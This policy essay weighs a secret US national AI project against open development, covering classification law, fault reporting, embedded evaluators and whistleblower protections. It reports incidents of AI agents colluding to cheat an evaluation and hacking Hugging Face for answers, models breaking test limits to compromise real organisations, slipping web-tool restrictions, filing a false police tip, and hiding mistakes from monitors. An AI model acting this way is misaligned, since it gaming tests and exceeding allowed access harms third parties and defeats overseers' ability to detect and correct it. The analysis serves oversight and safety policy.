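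Safety would have to compete with other uses of the lead. Marsh lists several ways a race under Plan B could end. The US might use superintelligence to impose its will on China and the rest of the world, or hand control to AI systems before anyone was sure they were safe. China might see this coming and escalate, perhaps to world war. Or the two countries might still make a deal, though years of secret chip-building would make it harder to verify. An official who believes that superintelligence brings decisive power will be strongly tempted to use the lead to gain power, and will be able to present that as the cautious choice.

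A US lead might help bring about an agreement, since a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to call it off. Marsh takes this possibility seriously but worries that the US may see less need for a deal the further ahead it gets. Marsh therefore thinks that a law letting the government consolidate computing power for a race is one of the riskier options, even though it could improve the outcome if no agreement is reached.

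Leaders would find it even harder to wait when a failure is hidden. Most would accept a delay if a model had just broken out of its test environment. But suppose the model passes its tests, and the safety team wants six more months because a sufficiently capable model might have learned to pass them without being safe. The safety team can't say whether there is anything to find, but the military can describe exactly what it would lose by waiting. Leaders might agree to wait one more month and then approve another training run.

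If the US paused alone, critics would also object that the pause helps China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes analysts in the AI Futures scenario who insist that China would continue its own research if the US slowed down alone, and would gain a dangerous advantage. The objection is weaker for a project with a real lead than for a company without one, because the project would plan to resume work before China caught up. But the objection gets stronger every month, and it would be strongest in the last months of the lead, when researchers would know most about the model.

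There are some reasons to think the US would spend a larger lead on safety. Government leaders wouldn't lose customers or investors by waiting, and a model that escaped control would endanger them along with everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in autumn 2026 despite having close competitors, so people who have spent years trying to build AGI can decide to stop for a while. A president with a year's lead would be under less pressure than those companies were.

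The answer may depend a lot on what prompts the government to start a project. If it were responding to a Chinese breakthrough, the project's leaders would have to argue against the project's purpose whenever they wanted to wait, unless binding rules determined when to wait. If the project instead followed a serious accident with an American model, its leaders could defend a delay with the same reasons they had given for starting it.

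## How would classification change the finding and fixing of faults?

Even if leaders were willing to wait, they could waste the time they had gained if secrecy slowed their researchers down. In the worked example above, adding one month to each round reduced a patient project from eight rounds to six. The delay from classification would depend on who may read a fault report and how long it takes to give someone new access.

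### How US classification works

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classified information according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To read any of it, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can read a particular piece of information only if an official agrees that they need to know it for their work.

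Agencies divide their most sensitive work further into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. A compartment might cover one spy satellite or, in a national AI project, one training method. People usually handle such material in guarded rooms without phones, on computers cut off from the internet.

In 2025 the government took roughly eight months to process a typical Top Secret application, though it can grant interim access sooner. Foreign nationals can't normally get a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with a rare skill limited access to specified information, but only up to Secret. These rules would exclude many AI researchers from a Top Secret project. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China will have become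 US citizens, so the figures don't show exactly how many people a project would lose. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, or to classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. But the official who applies these rules may be the one facing embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily challenge a decision about a document they have never seen.

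The rules for information about nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing or making them is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a rule known as "born secret". A university physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would have created secret information, even with no official involved. Congress loosened the law in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, but kept the "born secret" rule.

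### Could the government classify AI research?

Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't cover research that a private company funds itself. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could cover that research. They regard classification as a sound way to restrict dangerous AI but expect it to face serious legal challenges.

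Congress would have to pass the law first, because courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political importance. No agency has a general power to classify AI research. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act would help, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of important goods. They also worry about delay, since White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 180, and review of the final rule 90 more. An exemption for military matters might shorten this, but they want Congress to write explicit exemptions into the law.

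Free speech is the harder problem. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and two courts treated his source code as protected speech. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss. It probably doesn't protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody uses them to express ideas to other people.

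A ban on publishing research would be a "prior restraint" (censorship before publication), which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Another newspaper then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule.

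In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government had no demonstration of AI's destructive power to show a judge, but it would have more to show now. A paper with a working attack on the internet's encryption might meet the standard, but a paper on why a model deceives its testers probably wouldn't. If so, the courts would give outside safety research more protection than dangerous discoveries, which seems roughly right.

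A national project could avoid most of these lawsuits, though. The government could classify work its staff and contractors did for it, and enforce their non-disclosure agreements. The Supreme Court allowed it to enforce such an agreement against a former CIA officer in 1980. Outside researchers would keep their right to publish but would have no access to the strongest models.

### Noticing and reporting a fault

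A project that kept its models from the public would need far more testing to find rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, while a million uses have a 63% chance. The project could have AI agents run millions of tests, but the agents might all try similar things.

Classification would also exclude many of the researchers who look for faults. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of missing it. AISI might keep its access to a classified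 project, because the United States shares a lot of secret intelligence with Britain, but a university laboratory in Zurich almost certainly wouldn't get any.

Someone who finds a fault has to tell a person who can act on it. OpenAI had trouble with this in the summer of 2026, even without classification. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the missed chances. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. On 27 June, an automated alert led another team to evidence of the same activity. On 5 July, the board went down, which triggered a security incident. About 1,200 agents had been using the board to cheat on an evaluation, and on 11 July about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI needed another week to understand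 what had happened.

Several people at OpenAI knew part of what had happened, and no rule stopped them from telling each other. Dividing a classified project into compartments would create such a rule. A researcher who saw a strange message might not be allowed to ask another team whether it had seen one too, or might not know that the team existed.

Secrecy brought the Manhattan Project close to disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water makes a chain reaction easier to start, because the army had kept the physics from them for security reasons. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, noticed the danger, but the plant's engineers couldn't make the storage safe until the officers in charge let Feynman explain the danger to them.

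### Finding the cause

Suppose a project's model starts hiding its mistakes, and the person who understands this behaviour best is a Canadian professor. She might never get access to it. An American with the same expertise could wait eight months for a clearance, long enough for two three-month rounds. The project could clear a reserve of experts in advance, but it would have to guess what kinds of faults would arise.

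The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what investigators need. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, and they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read them. According to Jackson and Ford, OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and didn't let them use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

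The three investigators received a much more complete set of data only near the end of their investigation. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents were trying to do. Need-to-know rules would make this problem worse, because someone would have to decide which records were relevant before anybody knew the cause.

### Fixing the fault and testing the fix

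Classification would probably interfere least with fixing a fault. The people who change a model's training would already have access to the model, although they might have to wait for permission to install new software on a secure network.

The greater difficulty is that classification might keep the fix inside the project. If a foreign company's model had the same fault, its developers would then have to discover the problem and the solution for themselves. The fault could still cause an accident in their model, even if the project had repaired its own years before.

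It helps if some of the people testing a fix had no part in designing it. The original team wants the fix to have worked, and it may test only for the behaviour it already knows about. A capable model might also learn to recognise the project's usual tests. Outsiders with different methods would be more likely to use tests the model doesn't recognise, but a classified project would have fewer such outsiders.

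### What companies learned from public incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face told the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI admitted their role on 21 July. A classified project might have stayed silent, and the victim would then have kept looking for a criminal gang.

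OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within nine days it had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the tests connected to the internet.

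Anthropic began its first search after a rival's admission, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts requested by METR, an outside organization, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them without finding any further cases as serious.

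Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds of less serious behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. One submitted form was an invented tip to the police, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. Other developers still got enough information to look for similar behaviour in their own models.

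Companies choose what goes into these reports, which limits their value. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks that left agents without a safe exit. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. Researchers would want to read that reasoning to work out why the agents behaved as they did.

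The 2026 incidents are good evidence that public reports help other companies detect faults, since Anthropic found its break-ins quickly after OpenAI's disclosure. They are weaker evidence that the reports help with later steps like fixing the faults, because nobody has yet shown that outside readers supplied a fix the companies would have missed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some information is too sensitive to publish, so companies have begun to let outsiders see it in private. In October Anthropic announced that METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without revealing details that could help criminals or competitors. Six people from METR received company equipment and desks, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports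 that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

Anthropic soon used this power heavily. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The paper explains that the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take a lot on trust, although METR could tell them so and describe what was missing.

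OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

A national project could have embedded evaluators too, if they had clearances. Government auditors already examine secret programmes and publish shortened reports. But if METR disagreed with Anthropic, it could end their arrangement and explain why in public, while a cleared evaluator who described a classified fault without permission could go to prison.

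### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo objects to secret development whether a company or a government runs it. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he posted in April 2025, argues roughly as follows:

1. The first AGI will probably be secret for some months. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months already passed between the creation of a new capability and its announcement.
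2. Its makers will want to keep it secret for longer, because they fear a public backlash, faster competition or an order to stop. They will use it to build stronger systems in the meantime.
3. They will bring in the White House, which can help with security and is less likely to shut down a project it already knows about.
4. Only a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether the AI can be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
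5. Some faults lead an AI to stop people from noticing or correcting them. Once AI is more capable than people and has wide access, one such fault could be catastrophic.
6. A small group in a hurry will probably miss at least one. The likeliest result is a dangerous AI that its makers believe is safe. If it happens to be safe, a tiny group will have enormous power.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he decided that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out about the project whatever the American public knew. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

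He wants the public to know what developers' strongest models can do, and at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use. He doesn't want developers to release their strongest models for anyone to download. Developers would publish a "safety case", a detailed argument that their work is safe, and their employees could criticize it openly. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, though he is less sure of the policies than of the danger.

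Adding researchers would most speed up detecting faults and finding their causes. The number of correction rounds wouldn't rise in proportion. Ten thousand researchers might find many faults, but the developer would still have to retrain the model with a limited number of computers and engineers.

Kokotajlo's proposal also carries a security risk, because a rival could use some of the 10,000 accounts for distillation. Monitoring would catch some of this, but the rival would need only a few undetected accounts. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would help some bad actors, but he thinks project leaders would exaggerate the harm, since a safety argument does little to help a rival train a model.

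Another worry is that announcements would speed up other American developers, which probably can't spy as well as a foreign intelligence service. That is a reason for a private company to keep quiet, but a weak one for a national project that merged the companies, because it would have no domestic competitors.

### The case for a closed project

Defenders of a classified project can fairly answer that Kokotajlo is comparing it with an openness that doesn't exist. Private companies already keep secrets from one another, as Anthropic did recently when it removed evidence from METR's assessment. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems their own tests might have missed, but they used publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Inside one project, the same teams could examine unreleased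 models, training records and failed experiments. They could also have learned of the Hugging Face incident on the day OpenAI understood it, without waiting for a public statement.

A project can keep its work secret from the outside world and still let its own scientists share information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, preferred to strictly limit what each group knew about the others' work, but Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where scientists from different groups discussed the whole problem. American nuclear weapons laboratories have long reviewed each other's work in secret. The government has also used JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, to check the laboratories' conclusions. In 2006, JASON reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium in nuclear weapons would last.

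These examples show that secret work can have competent critics. But JASON has had only a few dozen members at a time, and the physics of plutonium changes slowly. Every few months, reviewers of a classified AI project would have to learn how a new model behaves.

Secrecy could also give the project more time by protecting the US lead. In the earlier example, a project with four-month rounds needed six extra months to match companies with three-month rounds. Preventing the theft of one model could make up for that if a rival would need six months to catch up without the stolen model. If spies got the model anyway, the project would lose that gain and still have slower rounds.

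### When withholding is justified

Some discoveries are dangerous to publish. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the public faced no immediate threat.

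This was a good case for secrecy because the people who had to act didn't need the details. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, don't have the same weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without knowing the method for breaking the old ones, which a criminal would need. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publication endangered nobody, and outsiders could check the work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether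 it recovered a key from a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler improvement and needed more expert attention.

Nobody outside the companies could check the December findings, and the partial warnings caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging the threat, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Earlier that week, Anthropic had also announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers soon judged impractical. The companies gave up this kind of quick assessment when they withheld the other findings, though they were probably right to withhold them.

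The same test, whether the people who must act need the details, gives different answers for different findings:

| Finding | Who has to act | Do they need the details? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in widely used cryptography | Anyone who relies on it | No, if a safe replacement exists |
| A way to jailbreak a released model | Mainly its developer | Yes, but the public can wait for the fix |
| Agents escaping a test environment | Every developer running similar tests | Yes, enough to search their own records |
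| A training method that teaches models to hide cheating | Every developer using that method | Yes, though some details may help rivals |

Classification handles the first two cases fairly well. It handles the others badly, because many of the people who need the information would be foreign or work outside the project. In the December disclosure, two private companies kept dangerous details secret, warned the government and told the public what to do, without relying on a national project. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States do such research, so the secret may not last long.

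### What aviation suggests

People in civil aviation learned how dangerous it is to keep safety warnings in separate organisations. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

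The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA usually doesn't penalize someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a database. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its findings.

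The armed forces keep more of their crash investigations secret. After a military crash, safety investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. The services withhold those statements and the investigators' analysis from the public and use them only to prevent accidents. For serious crashes, the Air Force holds a separate investigation and releases that report. The secrecy is meant to improve safety, since a pilot who fears a court martial may not admit to misreading an instrument.

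Official reviews have found problems with how the services share what they learn. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the services' safety centres didn't collect accident data consistently, which made common causes harder to find. In 2020 the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, created by Congress, counted 198 deaths and 157 destroyed aircraft outside combat over six years. It recommended a joint safety council to coordinate the services' work. But it also blamed too little flying time, worn-out crews and unreliable funding, so its findings don't show that restricted reports caused the crashes. Comparing military and civil accident rates wouldn't show whether they did, because military flying is more dangerous anyway.

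Open reporting can fail as well. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners there had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases the aircraft had been much closer. The FAA had access to the data but didn't move the helicopter route in time.

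The comparison with aviation supports a national project that keeps people's names confidential but shares the lessons from their mistakes. A researcher could report a fault in confidence, and the project could then send a description of it to every team, or to other developers. Aviation can do this easily because a report about a misread chart is of almost no use to an enemy. A report on an AI fault may reveal how to train a stronger model or break a model's safeguards, so someone would have to edit it first, which would take time.

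The aviation industry also learns from thousands of small failures, and it can keep improving even after its worst crashes. Developers of very powerful AI might not survive their worst failure, so they have more reason than airlines to share early warnings. But they also have more reason to worry about who else reads those warnings. An AI model may even learn from published reports which of its tricks people have noticed.

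## Could staff, Congress and the courts still raise the alarm?

A confidential reporting system like aviation's works only if a report reaches someone willing to act on it. Suppose a safety researcher finds signs that a new model is hiding its behaviour from the people monitoring it. Her managers think the evidence is thin and plan to start training a stronger model in three months. Her options depend on whether she works for a private company or a national project and, within a project, on who employs her.

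### At a private company

The researcher's main protection in California is the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to prevent such a report. She almost certainly qualifies, because the term covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own manager or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

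Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee every month and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. A report filed just after a quarterly briefing might therefore not reach the directors until the new training run is about to start.

If the company fires her, she can ask a court for a temporary order against the dismissal while the case is pending. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

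The law does less to ensure that anyone acts on a warning. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law. A risk also counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. A researcher who has only seen a model conceal small mistakes would find that hard to show. She might do better to report that the company is breaking its own published safety framework, which is illegal under SB 53 and which any employee can report.

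Contractors and outside evaluators might spot the same fault but have less protection. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, and LawAI notes that the provisions don't cover outside evaluators either. The law also applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. One such model brings the whole company under the law, including risks from its smaller models. But if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that strong models need, a company could build a dangerous model without ever being covered.

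Confidentiality agreements used to be a bigger obstacle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were still legal.

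No federal law fills the gap yet. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties, but PolicySoup's bill tracker, on its *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page, still listed it in committee in July 2026. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, give people who suffered retaliation double back pay, and stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticise a phrase that protects warnings about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An employer could cite almost any response, however weak, as a defence.

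Other bills have not got much further. A June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section against retaliation. By September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three main frontier AI bills of December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). SB 53 would therefore probably survive them.

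### What happened to people who spoke

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) treats the case as a failure of self-regulation, but Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen all the evidence.

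SB 53 might not help Korbak even if his account is right, because METR is not on the law's list of people a covered employee can safely report to. But the three researchers were still able to publish a letter about their dismissal, and newspapers around the world covered it.

Resigning in public can work faster than any official route. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention within days, which grew when the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown. His resignation was only partly responsible, since the summer's incidents had already alarmed people. His post described a general fear, and a warning about a particular model would have been more likely to reveal company secrets.

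### A civil servant in a national project

If the government employed the researcher directly, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 would probably protect her. It covers most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That is broader than SB 53, because she wouldn't have to show that 50 people might be hurt.

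She could take her warning, including classified details, to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases. It has 45 days to decide whether she is probably right. If it decides she is, it must require the head of her agency to investigate and report back within 60 days, though it can allow more time. Even without an extension, the process could take 105 days, so the new training run could begin two weeks before the report was due. The agency would also be investigating itself. The Special Counsel can send the report to the president and Congress with critical comments, but can't stop the run.

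The danger also has to be specific enough. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that short staffing was putting the public at risk. She lost her job the next year and won it back in 2011. In her case, a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. The researcher could easily show that the harm would be bad enough, but if she thought there was a 5% chance of disaster within two years, she might not be able to show that it was likely or soon enough.

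The Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on retaliation against civil servants, can suspend a dismissal for 45 days at the Special Counsel's request. A full ruling can take far longer. From January 2017 to March 2022, the board had too few members to decide appeals, and about 3,800 cases piled up.

The act doesn't cover the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), several other intelligence agencies, or officials in policy-making posts. A president can also exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. An AGI project wouldn't obviously fit that description, but a president who wanted tight control might try to exclude it anyway.

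### A contractor's employee

Many people in a national project would probably work for contractors. Contractors run Los Alamos and most of the other national laboratories, and in Aschenbrenner's version of the project, the AI companies would work for the government much as Boeing does. A researcher could therefore stay with the same employer while the laws that apply to her changed.

SB 53 might then protect her much less. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the government could write terms that override some of the law's protections. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

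Federal law would replace part of what she lost. Gitau and colleagues cite one statute that covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and a similar statute covers the Pentagon's contractors. She could report a substantial and specific danger to a member of Congress, the official overseeing the contract, or an inspector general, who is a government agency's internal watchdog. If her employer retaliated, the inspector general would have 180 days to investigate, and she could sue in federal court if she had no remedy after 210 days. These laws don't cover work for intelligence agencies, and they don't let her give classified information to people without clearance.

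The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found failings in how the two departments most likely to host a project handle retaliation complaints. In 2016 it reported that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation by contractors in 20 years. In 2019 it reported that about 85% of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations into reprisals and misconduct by senior officials had overrun their time limits in the previous financial year. The delays don't show that the complaints were justified, but a researcher would have to plan for a long time without a salary.

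### An intelligence employee

If the project belonged to the NSA, the researcher would have the fastest route on paper. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, she could take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The process would take up to 21 days, leaving more than two months before the training run.

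In practice, the agency head might withhold a complaint from Congress. A complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, filed on 12 August 2019, took 44 days to reach the congressional committees because the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on legal advice. Congress later gave inspectors general the authority to decide what counts as urgent. Even so, a complaint about a later director, Tulsi Gabbard, filed in May 2025, did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026, partly because of arguments over how to share such highly classified material. The inspector general's office had not found the allegation against her credible.

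The statute also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The researcher has a strong claim if she reports that managers falsified a test. A warning that they should wait six months because the tests can't rule out deception may be more important, but the inspector general could treat it as a policy disagreement.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid retaliation. Later laws and a presidential directive do, but the executive branch enforces them. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that staff of the intelligence community's inspector general had examined 190 retaliation claims at six agencies and found that only one whistleblower had won, after 742 days. Some of the other claims were surely weak, but outsiders can't tell how many because the office never finished the study.

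### Losing a clearance

In any of these three jobs, the project could remove the researcher without formally firing her for what she said. It could suspend her clearance, which she needs to do the work.

Courts will rarely overturn a decision to deny or revoke a security clearance. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the reasons for the denial. A federal appeals court later applied the same rule to an employee who said he had lost his clearance for whistleblowing.

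The law forbids agencies from taking away an employee's clearance as punishment for a protected report. The employee can appeal within the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, which can only recommend a remedy. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department had no adequate way for employees to claim retaliation when their clearances had been suspended for more than a year. Some FBI employees had gone without pay during that time.

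Losing a clearance would do more harm to an AI researcher than to most people, because the project would be the only employer in her field.

| Employer | Main official route | Legal time limit for handling a warning | Who rules on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company in California | State attorney general | None | State court |
| Federal agency | Office of Special Counsel | 105 days, extendable | Merit Systems Protection Board |
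| Federal contractor | Inspector general or Congress | None | Agency head, then a federal court |
| Intelligence agency | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | 21 days | The agency, with review by inspectors general |

If the dispute were over a clearance, neither the Merit Systems Protection Board nor a court would normally review the reasons for the decision.

### Going to the press

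A public warning can work quickly. In 2003 the air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off certain long flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress protested, and officials dropped the plan within about a day. The government fired MacLean in 2006 when it learned that he was the source. He won in the Supreme Court in 2015 because only an agency regulation had made the information secret. The Whistleblower Protection Act would not have protected him if the information had been classified.

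A researcher in a national project could go to prison for raising the alarm if she disclosed national defense information. Under the Espionage Act, giving such information to a person not entitled to receive it carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor's employee, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years for sending a news site one classified report. A separate law punishes disclosures about codes and communications intelligence, which could matter for a model that finds weaknesses in encryption.

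A private employee who goes to the press can also lose her job, and her company can sue her for revealing trade secrets, but she doesn't normally face prison for telling a journalist that her employer's model frightens her. Federal law gives her immunity if she reveals them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

### What Congress could see

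Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but they depend on the executive branch to tell them what secret programmes exist. The Pentagon must normally give the defense committees 30 days' notice before it starts a special access programme, its most closely guarded kind, and a report every year. The defense secretary can waive the full report for an especially sensitive programme and brief only the senior member of each party on those committees. If a frontier AI project were handled this way, those few members would have to judge it, often without a technical adviser in the room.

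Similar rules have left members of Congress uninformed before. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on CIA torture, the agency told only the committee's leaders about its harsh interrogation methods in 2002. It did not tell the other members until September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed the programme to the public. An AI project that kept a fault from most of the committee for four years would have trained many new models in that time.

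The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the record. If the researcher persuaded one member that the danger was real, that member could tell the country the same day. Members hardly ever do this, since they could lose their committee seats and with them any further access, but the possibility might make project leaders take a committee's private objections more seriously.

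### What the courts could see

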